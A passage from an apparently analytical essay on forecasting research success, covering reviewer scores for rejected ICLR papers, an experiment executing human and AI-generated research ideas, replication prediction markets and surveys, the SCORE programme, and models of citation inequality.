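Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the reasoning behind this on 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. ICLR publishes reviewers' scores for rejected papers, and many of these papers later appear elsewhere and gain citations, which avoids the main difficulty with funded grants. Wang supposed that the conference could accept 10% more papers each year, and filled the extra places in several ways. Wang then measured each paper's citations over two years as a percentile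 among submissions from the same year.

| Rule for filling the extra places | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 (4.1 to 8.7) |
| Highest single score | 5.6 (3.6 to 8.5) |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | 1.9 (−0.3 to 4.3) |
| One reviewer much keener than the rest | −1.1 (−3.6 to 1.0) |

Choosing by average score beat choosing by lone support by 7.75 points. It did even better with fewer extra places, beating a lottery by 10.7 points when those places equalled 1% of acceptances. Reviewers' scores therefore contain useful information well below the cut-off, which is a reason not to choose among all rejected papers by lottery.

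The comparison is less fair to golden tickets than it first appears. To isolate lone support, Wang measured the gap between the two highest scores and removed the part that the average score could predict. A reviewer with a real ticket would simply back a favourite. That is closer to choosing by the highest single score, which did almost as well as the average. The reviewer might also know something that isn't reflected in the score. Golden tickets are also meant to find rare breakthroughs, which an average citation percentile can easily miss.

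Wang's papers were also finished work rather than proposals, and no citation record could be found for about 30% of them. For real proposals, Wang cites a natural experiment from around the time of the American economic stimulus of 2009, when extra money allowed the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute to fund 165 applications that would normally have fallen just below the cut-off. Their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants that had scored above it. This fits Fang and colleagues' view that panels struggle to rank applications close to the cut-off, although a difference could have gone undetected in a sample of this size.

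### From a promising idea to a finished project

Carrying out a set of ideas regardless of their scores would show directly how well reviewers can judge research in advance. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 2025) did this on a small scale with 43 ideas for research on language models. Human experts wrote 19 of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, generated the other 24. Reviewers had already scored the written proposals for all 43 from 1 to 10 in an earlier study. Si and colleagues then assigned the ideas at random to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote short papers. A new group of reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

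| | Human ideas: before → after | AI ideas: before → after | Correlation, human ideas | Correlation, AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas initially scored well above the other group but ended up with lower scores on every measure, although the final differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The model is now more than two years old, so the result is weak evidence of how good AI ideas are today. It is better evidence about the reviewers' judgment, because they had preferred ideas that turned out no better than the alternative.

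On average, reviewers' expectations of the human ideas' novelty, excitement and effectiveness were almost exactly correct. But the scores of individual ideas before and after execution were nearly unrelated, so picking the ideas with the best initial scores would have achieved very little. With only 19 human and 24 AI ideas, the correlations are imprecise. For the human ideas' overall scores, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so reviewers may have had moderate skill. Disagreement among reviewers would also have kept the correlations low even if the ideas' merits had been fully visible from the start.

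The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the experiments, they often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. One wrote that an idea was "pretty hard to predict" and that everything depended on the experiments. After execution, almost all reviewers considered the results and noticed weak comparisons and heavy computing requirements that nobody had mentioned before. The AI proposals also included studies that proved impractical, such as those that required recruiting native speakers of many languages. In six projects, the researchers replaced human evaluation with automatic scoring, but leaving those projects out did not change the conclusions.

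Only one of the 66 researchers who started had to stop because the idea was too vague. The others who dropped out had personal reasons, so the results don't come only from the easiest ideas. But all 43 projects were about ways of prompting language models, and Si and colleagues had asked for ideas that would take at most three months. Reviewers might be better or worse at judging longer research programmes.

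### Novel work

Citations may be the wrong test if reviewers systematically undervalue new ideas, because work that is never funded has no chance to be cited. Studies of funding competitions give this worry some support. According to Wang, a systematic review of 105 studies concluded that the clearest documented effect of grant review was a bias against innovative work. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) describe a competition for biomedical seed grants in which very novel proposals did worse than moderately novel ones, even though the applicants had similar track records.

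But Teplitskiy and colleagues found that journals favoured novel manuscripts. They analysed more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to Cell, Cell Reports and 47 physical science journals, and rated a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that papers rarely cite together. The journals accepted 32% of manuscripts overall, and the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth. At Cell, editors favoured the most novel manuscripts by 18 percentage points even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic. Reviewers disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others.

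The journals also favored manuscripts whose references were mostly conventional. These had an even larger advantage, 19.9 points over the least conventional, although Cell was an exception. The most successful manuscripts generally made a few unusual connections but drew mostly on familiar work.

Missing data could have affected these results. Teplitskiy and colleagues mostly measured novelty from the published version of each paper, so they left out rejected manuscripts they could not trace to a later publication. For Cell, this excluded about half of all rejected manuscripts. If novel manuscripts were especially hard to trace after a rejection, the analysis would exaggerate their success. An unusual mix of references is also only one kind of novelty, so the measure could miss a paper that contradicts its field's main theory but cites all the usual journals.

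Still, the findings about journals and funders could both be right. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased reviewers favour novelty in finished papers and avoid it in proposals. Suppose a reviewer thinks a safe hypothesis has an 80% chance of being true and would be worth 1 if true, while a surprising one has a 10% chance and would be worth 5. Before the experiments, the safe project has an expected value of 0.8 and the surprising one 0.5. If the experiments show that both hypotheses are true, the safe paper is worth 1 and the surprising one 5, so the reviewer now prefers the surprising one by the same standards.

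Journals receive a skewed sample of novel research, because failed projects often never become manuscripts. Editors can therefore welcome the novel papers they receive even if most novel projects fail. A grant panel that rejects a risky proposal may have predicted its chances correctly. Whether the panel should fund it anyway depends on how valuable a rare success would be, a question that expected-utility methods of grant review address.

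### What outsiders and authors each see

Outsiders can compare work by different people, whereas an author's ranking of their own papers covers only one person's work. Outsiders also seem to estimate the overall chance of success more accurately. The forecasters of COVID-19 preprints overestimated publication by 13 points, while authors at NeurIPS overestimated acceptance by more than 40. The tasks differ because a preprint can be published in any journal, but the gap is large. Outsiders are also numerous enough for their errors to cancel out, whereas co-authors are few and share the same hopes and much of the same information.

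Authors know things that a manuscript or proposal leaves out, such as which results were fragile and which experiments they tried first. That may be why ICML authors' rankings added information to reviewers' scores. Grant applicants might have a similar advantage in ranking their own proposals, but none of the studies of grant panels included such rankings.

Topic experts on grant panels fall between these two positions, since they have no part in the project but know its subject almost as well as the applicant does. Franzoni and colleagues found that these experts' scores were better at predicting which proposals would do well, but that the experts expected too much from their favourites. The leaders of clinical trials showed the same pattern. Being close to the work seems to help people rank projects but make them too hopeful about the best ones. A funder could therefore use topic experts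 to rank proposals and estimate the success rate from the record of similar projects.

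## Predicting which findings will replicate

Forecasting replication is a more direct test of whether people can recognise sound research than forecasting acceptance or citations. Since 2012, several teams repeating published studies have asked other scientists to predict the results before they were known. These forecasters could read the whole paper and the replication plan, and they knew what would count as a success.

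### Three ways to collect forecasts

The simplest method is a survey. Each person states a probability that the finding will replicate, and the organisers average the answers. Averaging cancels out individual errors, but it also pulls forecasts towards the middle. If five people spot a serious flaw and say 10%, while five others miss it and say 60%, the average is 35%.

A prediction market, like the two in the brain-imaging study, gives more weight to people who are confident in their predictions. Participants receive tokens, which the organisers exchange for money at the end, and use them to trade contracts. Each contract pays one token if the finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. Participants can bet heavily on failure if they have spotted a flaw, or leave a contract alone if they have no opinion.

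The third method is structured group discussion. The repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne uses the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each member of a small group reads the paper and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible probabilities and a best estimate, with reasons. The members then see and discuss each other's answers before each gives a second private estimate, so nobody has to agree with the group. A formula combines these second estimates into one forecast. The project used the protocol on 4,000 published claims and combined the estimates in 38 ways, according to *repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the data.

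### How a replication market sets its prices

Replication markets are small. In the four projects that Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled in *Predicting replicability*, traders made an average of 76 trades per finding over about two weeks. A trader could wait a long time for someone to take the other side of a bet, so the organisers used an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a stated price. It set prices using the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule.

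Let $q_Y$ and $q_N$ be the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders hold, and let $b$ be a constant chosen by the organisers. The program keeps track of

$$C = b\,\ln\!\left(e^{q_Y/b} + e^{q_N/b}\right),$$

and each trader pays the amount by which their purchase raises $C$. The current price of a "yes" share is

$$p = \frac{e^{q_Y/b}}{e^{q_Y/b} + e^{q_N/b}}.$$

If $b = 100$ and nobody has traded yet, the price is 0.50 and $C$ is 69.3. A trader who then buys 50 "yes" shares raises the price to 0.62 and $C$ to 97.4, so the shares cost 28.1 tokens. The trader gains 21.9 tokens if the finding replicates and loses 28.1 if it doesn't.

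Suppose this trader believes the chance of replication is 62%. Another 50 shares would cost 33.9 tokens, because the price rises as the trader buys, but by the trader's own estimate they would pay back only about 31 on average. The trader therefore does best to stop at 0.62. In general, someone who moves the price from $p_0$ to $p_1$ gains $b\ln(p_1/p_0)$ if the finding replicates and $b\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$ if it fails. The expected gain is largest when $p_1$ equals the trader's true belief, so traders have no incentive to exaggerate, as is also true under the Brier score.

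The constant $b$ determines how far each purchase moves the price. With $b = 50$, the same 50 shares would push the price to 0.73. A larger $b$ makes prices steadier but raises the organisers' maximum loss, which is $b \ln 2$ for a market that opens at 0.50, or 69 tokens in the example. Real traders may stop before the price reaches their belief because they run out of tokens or dislike risk, so the price only roughly matches the group's opinion.

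### The record on 160 findings

Gordon and colleagues' four projects covered 103 findings, mostly from psychology and experimental economics. If a market price of 50% or more counts as a prediction that a finding will replicate, the markets were right about 75 findings (73%). The same people's average survey answers were right about 68 (66%). *Forecasting Replications with Prediction Markets and Surveys*, a conference poster by Gordon, Viganola and Pfeiffer, gives Brier scores of 0.192 for the markets and 0.205 for the surveys. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

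Forecasts were less accurate in two later studies. In one, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts for well-known studies of social psychology and decision making that students in Hong Kong were repeating. The traders, who each had $50 to bet with, expected 70% of the findings to replicate, but 57% did. The market and the survey were each right about 18 of the 28, with Brier scores of 0.22 and 0.24. Predicting the actual rate of 57% for every finding would have scored 0.245, almost the same as the survey.

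In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci and colleagues (2024) studied claims about human behaviour in the pandemic, such as who believed conspiracy theories. Replicators completed 29 sufficiently large replications. A separate team ran a prediction market on the same claims.

The last column of the table gives the accuracy a forecaster would have if they knew in advance whether success or failure was more common in each set and always predicted that outcome.

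| Findings | Number | Replicated | Average final price | Market right | Commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology papers from 2008 | 40 | 37.5% | 56% | 70% | 62.5% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, repeated in many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 54% |
| Social science in Science and Nature | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 62% |
| All four projects | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 51% |
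| Classic psychology studies | 28 | 57% | 70% | 64% | 57% |
| COVID-19 preprints | 29 | 66% | 62% | 69% | 66% |

Altogether, the markets correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate in 113 of 160 cases (71%), while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right in 97 (61%). The markets showed some skill, but not a lot, and none in economics by this measure.

Some of the forecasters' apparent errors may come from replications that missed real effects. In the first two projects in the table, replicators chose samples that gave them about a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. But original effects tend to be inflated. In the replications reported in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the median effect (measured as a correlation) was 0.10, against 0.25 in the original studies. If a true effect is half the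 size first reported, a replication designed to have a 90% chance of detecting it has only about a 37% chance, so a forecaster who correctly judges the effect to be real will usually be scored as wrong.

In the next two projects, which used much larger samples, the markets correctly predicted the replication results for 36 of 45 findings (80%), compared with 39 of 58 (67%) in the first two. The projects also differed in subject matter and in how they chose findings, so sample size may not fully explain the difference.

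### Forecasts that are too high and too close together

Across the 103 findings, the average market price was 14 points above the actual replication rate, and the average survey answer was 12 points above it. Forecasts of failure were therefore much more reliable than forecasts of success. Of the 31 findings that the markets forecast would fail to replicate, 28 failed, while only 47 of the 72 forecast to replicate did so. Pessimistic judgements were also more reliable than hopeful ones among NeurIPS authors and topic experts on grant panels.

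A second fault of the survey averages was that averaging pulled them towards the middle. Their standard deviation across findings was 14 points, compared with 21 for the market prices. Yet they were almost as good at indicating which findings would replicate. Their correlation with the outcomes was 0.56, compared with 0.58 for the prices.

The published averages, spreads and correlations are enough to work out the best straight-line correction for each method. For the markets it is roughly

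$$\text{corrected forecast} = 48.5\% + 1.38 \times (\text{price} - 62.7\%).$$

A price of 80% then means about 72%, a price of 60% means about 45%, and a price of 40% means about 17%. For the surveys, the multiplier is about 2, so the corrected forecasts differ from each other twice as much as the raw ones. After such a correction, the Brier score depends only on the base rate $a$ and the correlation $r$ between forecasts and outcomes:

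$$\text{Brier score} = a(1-a)(1-r^2).$$

This gives 0.165 for markets and 0.170 for surveys. Most of the market's advantage in the Brier score therefore came from bolder forecasts, not from a better ordering. (The correction uses the outcomes themselves, so it would work slightly less well on new findings.)

Researchers can also improve a survey's predictions without knowing any outcomes. Gordon, Viganola and Pfeiffer found that people whose answers varied more from one finding to another were more accurate. Averaging the answers of only the quarter of participants who varied most raised accuracy from 66% to 76% and lowered the Brier score to 0.181, better than the market's. However, they tested this pattern on the same data in which they noticed it.

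Surveys are cheaper than markets and can cover many more findings, so these results weaken the case for running a market. But participants always filled in the survey first and knew that a market would follow. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that this may have made participants answer the survey more carefully, and suggest randomising the order.

### A rule based on the p-value

Collecting expert opinion might be unnecessary if an obvious feature of the original paper predicts replication just as well. The leading candidate is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

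A smaller p-value should mean a better chance of replication. Suppose the original study estimated the effect exactly right and somebody repeats it with the same sample size. If the original p-value was 0.05, the repeat has a 50% chance of being significant. At 0.005 the chance is 80%, and at 0.001 it is 91%. Replicators usually collect more data than the original study did, which improves the odds, but findings that barely reached significance are also more likely to be due to chance.

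In the pooled data, 74% of findings with p-values of 0.005 or below replicated, compared with 28% of those with higher p-values. Judging from Gordon and colleagues' rates, the first group had 46 findings and the second had 57. A person who predicted success for every finding in the first group and failure for every finding in the second would have been right 75 times out of 103, as often as the markets were.

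The tie disappears when the forecasts are scored as probabilities and all three methods get the benefit of hindsight about the level.

| Forecast | Correlation with outcomes | Brier score as stated | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.58 | 0.192 | 0.165 |
| Survey average | 0.56 | 0.205 | 0.170 |
| p-value rule (74% or 28%) | 0.46 | – | 0.198 |

The rule has no score "as stated" because its two probabilities come from the outcomes. Comparing its 0.198 with the market's raw 0.192 is therefore unfair to the traders, who had to guess how often findings replicate. After correction, the experts are clearly ahead on these findings. Gordon, Viganola and Pfeiffer reach the same conclusion with a different statistical comparison. They found that the market price predicted outcomes better than the p-value did, and that the two together did better than the price alone.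 Traders evidently knew things that the p-value doesn't capture, but they gave it too little weight, even though they could see it in the paper.

The COVID-19 claims provide a fairer test of the rule because the market's organisers used p-values to set the opening prices. The opening prices were right for 22 of the 29 claims, the final prices for 20, and the survey averages for 21. Trading doesn't seem to have helped, although a difference of two claims could easily be due to chance. The rule also had weaknesses, since half of the ten claims that failed had original p-values of 0.001 or less.

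The objection is therefore mostly right about quick yes-or-no sorting, where the p-value takes no extra effort to obtain and does about as well as a crowd. It is less convincing when the exact odds matter. The p-value rule could also stop working if journals or funders relied on it, because authors would then have a stronger motive to search their data for small p-values. Nobody can use it to choose among studies that haven't been done yet.

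### SCORE and its conflicting numbers

The largest test of replication forecasting is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency. It began in 2019 and reported its main results in April 2026. Its 865 researchers sampled 3,900 papers from the social and behavioural sciences, hoping to find a fast way to rate how far a published claim can be trusted. Two teams collected human forecasts, repliCATS using the IDEA protocol and Replication Markets using surveys and prediction markets.

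In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues (2026) report results for two prediction methods, Replication Markets and repliCATS. Both reached a median AUC of 0.76, where guessing would score 0.5. The median share of correct yes-or-no predictions was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS.

Other accounts give higher figures. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), a press release from the Center for Open Science, which coordinated the replications, puts the success rates at 76% and 78% "by best performing metric". Jones (2026), a science journalist, writes in *Score* that people scored 76–78% at their best. In the New York Times, Zimmer (2026) says experts were right about three-quarters of the time.

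These figures are compatible, because Mody and colleagues give a median and a range for each method (68–76% for Replication Markets and 59–78% for repliCATS), and the press release quotes the top of each range. It seems to have swapped them, giving 76% to repliCATS and 78% to Replication Markets. The ranges presumably reflect different formulas for combining the individual forecasts. Nobody knows in advance which formula will be most accurate, and with dozens of formulas and few outcomes, the best result will be partly due to luck, so the medians are a better guide to what a new user could expect.

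The sample sizes vary even more. The two teams made forecasts for 3,000 papers, but Mody and colleagues checked them against only 37 replications. SCORE attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, so that check left out most of its replications. Zimmer mentions 132 replications. The source of that number is unclear, though the Center for Open Science also used 132 SCORE claims in a later contest for computer programs.

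The difference between 73% and 68% accuracy is two claims out of 37, and the true accuracy behind the 73% could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 85%. The identical AUCs also suggest that the two methods ranked the claims about equally well. Any real gap in accuracy would come from how many forecasts fell on the wrong side of 50%, which depends partly on how high or low each method's forecasts were overall.

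In an earlier test of the IDEA protocol, Wintle, Smith and colleagues found that participants predicted replication correctly 84% of the time, and that those who considered a wider range of reasons were more accurate. But the study covered only 25 claims, which other researchers had already tried to replicate, so participants could in principle have heard about some of the results. SCORE's 68% is probably closer to what the protocol achieves on new claims.

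### Who makes good forecasts

Experience in judging research helped little in predicting which of the COVID-19 claims would replicate. Marcoci and colleagues compared 98 experienced participants, mostly graduate students and researchers, with 88 undergraduates. Both groups used the IDEA protocol. After discussion, the experienced participants were right in 61% of their judgements and the undergraduates in 69%. Since 66% of the claims replicated, someone who predicted that every claim would replicate would have done about as well as the undergraduates.

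Both groups estimated the overall replication rate well, with the experienced participants expecting 65% of the claims to replicate and the undergraduates 69%. They were worse at predicting which claims would replicate. Their forecasts correlated with the outcomes at only 0.25 and 0.18, respectively, and neither correlation was clearly different from zero. Crowds usually do the opposite, ranking findings fairly well but expecting too many to replicate.

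Discussion hardly changed the experienced participants' forecasts. It changed the undergraduates' forecasts more, and tended to move them in the right direction. Scores on a quiz about statistics and replication did not predict accuracy. However, no participant specialised in all the topics, which ranged from humour during the Italian lockdown to the severity of the disease among older Mexicans. The forecasters had also expected every replication to use new data, but the replicators had to use existing data for 13 of the 29 claims. On the claims tested with new data, the groups of experienced participants were right 72% of the time.

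People without a doctorate in psychology can also predict replication to some extent. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 of them used short descriptions to judge whether 27 findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, or 67% when they were also told how strong the original evidence was. Much of what a forecaster needs therefore seems to be common sense about human behaviour and a measure of the strength of the original evidence.

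The laypeople's 67% accuracy is close to the 66% for expert surveys across all 103 findings, but this comparison overstates how well the laypeople did relative to the experts. The laypeople's 27 findings came from the two projects with the largest samples, where the averaged expert surveys were right about 34 of 45 findings, or 76%.

Experts can also do badly on their own subject. Marcoci and colleagues describe a survey in which cancer researchers, who averaged about 90 papers each, predicted the results of repeating five mouse experiments. None of the five replicated, and the researchers correctly predicted this in only 30% of cases. They did somewhat better (59%) at predicting whether the new effect would be at least about as large as the original. With no successful replications for comparison, we can't tell whether the researchers could distinguish good experiments from bad ones. They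 were far too optimistic about these five, but their predictions might have looked reasonable for a different five.

Predicting whether a theory will hold in a new setting is harder. Marcoci and colleagues mention another DARPA project, in which experts forecast the results of 22 such tests. Forecasts from markets and surveys were both right only half the time. Forecasting skill may therefore depend on having an earlier result that closely resembles the one being predicted.

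### Computer programs as forecasters

Automated forecasts would be much cheaper than crowds. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019), Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues trained statistical models on the results of four large replication projects. Early work of this kind was promising. SCORE then paid three teams to build more ambitious systems, including one that used a market in which the traders were programs.

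*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that these systems matched the spread of human judgements to a modest degree but failed at their main task, separating claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The developers had few replication results to work with, so they designed the systems to predict what human experts would say, which would have included any errors the experts made.

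Newer programs have done better. The Center for Open Science began a public contest in 2025, and its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* gives the scores from all three rounds. The table uses each team's best entry and compares the fifth of claims that the programs rated highest with the fifth they rated lowest.

| Round | Claims | Teams scoring better than 0.25 | Top fifth that replicated | Bottom fifth that replicated |
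|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points more than the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

In the third round, the programs still ranked the claims fairly well by likelihood of replicating, but many of their probabilities were too high. The teams had seen the results of the earlier rounds, in which 52% and 55% of claims replicated, but in the third round 46% did. The third-round claims also came from a different project, on health behaviour. Programs, like people, seem to have difficulty estimating what share of an unfamiliar set of studies will replicate.

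The contest doesn't show whether programs now match people, because no human forecasters competed on the same claims. The results also use each team's best entry, chosen afterward, so they look better than what a user would get by picking a program beforehand. Still, the improvement after the first round is large, and SCORE's negative finding about its own three systems should not be assumed to apply to current ones.

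### Deciding what to replicate

Even moderately accurate forecasts can help researchers decide which replications to pay for. If a well-calibrated forecast gives a finding a 50% chance of replicating, the forecast's expected squared error is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and doing the replication removes all of it. At 90% or 10%, the expected error is only 0.09. Funding a replication is therefore most useful when its outcome is uncertain and the truth of the finding matters for policy or later research.

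Replication markets are optimistic, so by the correction above, the most uncertain findings are those priced at about 64%. A funder who looked for prices near 50% would mostly pick findings that were likely to fail. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tested whether a market can choose which studies to repeat.

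Forecasts cannot replace replications. A market that is 71% accurate is wrong about more than one finding in four, and Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that running a replication is far more informative than predicting its result.

### Authors' forecasts of their own replications

None of these studies compares outsiders' forecasts with those of the original researchers, so they provide little evidence of how well researchers can predict whether their own work will replicate. In the four pooled projects, the replicators invited the original authors to comment on the planned design, but the forecasts that Gordon and colleagues analysed came from a general pool of researchers recruited through blogs, mailing lists and Twitter. Chandrashekar and colleagues also relied on volunteers from mailing lists and social media, while Marcoci and colleagues compared experienced researchers with students.

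Authors should have an advantage in ranking their own findings by how likely each is to replicate. They know how many analyses they tried before the published one, whether an unreported pilot study failed and how much the result depended on one unusual group of participants, none of which appears in the p-value. But their reputations are at stake, which gives them a reason to expect success, or at least to say they do.

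The closest evidence comes from leaders of clinical trials, who ranked trials fairly well by their chance of success but expected too many positive results. However, they were predicting a first result, while an author predicting a replication has already seen a positive result. That earlier result might make authors more confident than trial leaders without making them better informed.

A replication project could test this with little extra work. Before collecting data, the replicators could ask authors who have several findings in the project to rank them by how likely they are to replicate and give each a probability, then run a prediction market on the same findings. The answers would have to stay confidential until the results were in, since an author who publicly gave a finding a 30% chance would cast doubt on their own paper. The replicators should also collect the forecasts after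 the authors have commented on the design, because those comments could change the experiment.

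## Why influence is hard to predict

Even an unbiased judge who knew everything about a piece of research would make some forecasting errors. The NeurIPS organisers could measure these errors for conference acceptance by sending the same papers to two committees. Nobody can rerun the history of science to see whether the same papers would become influential, so the evidence on influence comes from citation records, mathematical models and an experiment with pop songs.

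### A few papers receive a large share of citations

The ICML 2023 papers that Su and colleagues followed had a mean of 14.73 citations but a median of 4, because a few highly cited papers, including one with 979 citations, raised the mean. Only a quarter of the papers had 11 or more. The 22 papers with more than 150 citations received at least a fifth of the total, more than the less cited half of the papers combined.

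An average therefore depends on whether it includes one of these few papers. If a research group's ten papers were drawn at random from this set, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one had more than 150 citations. One such paper would add more than 15 to the group's average, typically more than doubling it. Forecasting the group's average would mostly require forecasting whether it includes such a paper.

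Skew also makes it unclear which number a forecaster should give for a single paper. Predicting the mean of 14.73 for every paper would get the total number of citations right but be too high for at least three-quarters of the papers. Predicting the median of 4 would be too high about as often as too low, but the predicted total would be 73% too low.

In *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications*, Stegehuis, Litvak and Waltman (2018) forecast a probability distribution for a paper's long-term citation count. Their method uses the journal's impact factor and the paper's first citations to estimate the count that half of similar papers will exceed, the count that a tenth will exceed, and so on.

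### Cumulative advantage

Success is harder to predict if it leads to further success, because small early accidents can then grow into large differences. A skewed distribution of citations doesn't by itself make success unpredictable. If the most cited papers were simply far better than the rest, an expert might recognise them in advance.

Derek de Solla Price proposed a model of this process for citations, called cumulative advantage. In the model, a paper's chance of gaining the next citation is proportional to the number it already has (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015, *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*). One reason is that researchers find papers through the reference lists of other papers, which makes frequently cited papers more visible.

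Take two equally good papers, A and B, and give each a starting weight of 1 so that an uncited paper has a chance. The first citation is equally likely to go to either. If A gets it, A's weight is 2 and B's is 1, so A has a two-thirds chance of getting the next one. If A gets that too, its chance rises to three-quarters. The probability that A gets all of the first three citations is

$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac14,$$

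compared with one-eighth if each citation were an independent coin toss.

In this model, every possible split of the citations is equally likely. After 100 citations, a split of 100 to 0 is as likely as 50 to 50, and there is a 51% chance that one paper has at least 75. If independent coin tosses decided each citation, the chance of such a lopsided split would be less than one in a million. A judge who knew that the papers were equally good could not predict which would be cited more.

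Prediction becomes much easier after the first few citations. If paper A receives eight of the first ten, its long-run share will be 75% on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The early lead was due to luck, but its effects are lasting and visible.

Real citation counts could also be skewed because papers differ in *fitness*, the modellers' term for a paper's own power to attract citations, regardless of how many it already has. *Learning the mechanisms of network growth* (2024) shows that a sufficiently skewed distribution of fitness produces skewed citations without any cumulative advantage. It also cites an earlier study in which a model based on fitness matched citation networks better than one based on existing citations. A skewed distribution therefore doesn't prove that luck decided which papers were cited most. To separate the two explanations, researchers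 need to run the same contest several times from the start.

### The Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, recruited mostly from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and download it. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands, while the others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

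The researchers randomly assigned the people who saw download counts to eight separate "worlds". Every song started with no downloads in each world, and participants saw only the counts from their own world. Differences between the worlds therefore could not come from the songs or the kinds of people assigned to each world. The researchers measured each song's quality by its downloads among participants who saw no counts.

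Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, so social influence added unpredictability beyond ordinary differences in who took part. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first with the songs arranged randomly and then with them in order of popularity. Ordering them by popularity strengthened the social signal and made success both more unequal and less predictable.

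Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Share of downloads was hardest to predict for the best songs, which could be either moderate successes or huge hits, while rank was hardest to predict for songs in the middle.

*Leading the Herd astray* describes a follow-up with 12,207 participants in which the experimenters reversed the songs' true popularity ranking. It reports that the false popularity of most songs became real over time, although this did not happen for the market as a whole.

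Researchers choosing papers to cite have more reason to check quality than teenagers choosing songs, and the papers have to be relevant to their own work. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets than in their experiment, because of advertising, critics and media attention. Research has equivalents, such as prestigious journals and conference talks. The experiment shows how popularity can become unpredictable, but not how much of the variation in citations arises this way.

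### A formula for citations

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, combined cumulative advantage and fitness with ageing, the gradual loss of a paper's novelty. In their model, the number of citations that paper $i$ has gained by time $t$ after publication is

$$c_i(t) = m\left(e^{\lambda_i\,\Phi(z_i)}-1\right),$$

where $z_i = (\ln t-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$ is a rescaled measure of the paper's age. Here $m$ is the average number of references in a new paper, which they set at 30. The paper's relative fitness is $\lambda_i$, while $\mu_i$ governs how soon its citations peak and $\sigma_i$ how slowly they decline. The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as time passes. A paper's lifetime total is therefore

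$$c_i(\infty) = m\left(e^{\lambda_i}-1\right),$$

which depends on its fitness but not on how early its citations arrive.

A fitness of 1 gives about 52 citations, a fitness of 2 gives 192, and a fitness of 3 gives 573, so small errors in judging fitness become larger errors in forecasting citations. Someone who put a paper's fitness at 2.2 when it was 2 would predict 241 citations, 26% too many. Wang, Song and Barabási infer fitness from the citations a paper has already received, so the formula cannot help an author who is choosing a project.

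In a test on physics papers from the 1960s, the model used each paper's first five years of citations to forecast a range for its total at 30 years. The actual total fell within that range for 93.5% of the papers. This is evidence of good calibration, but a wide range is more likely to contain the actual total, so the figure doesn't show how precisely the model distinguishes one paper's future citations from another's.

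Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, objected that the model forecasts much worse than it fits the past. When they repeated the analysis, 14.75% of papers got implausible parameters, including a fitness above 10 (a fitness of 10 implies about 660,000 lifetime citations), and correspondingly enormous errors. They found that using a paper's early citation count as the estimate of its later count worked better.

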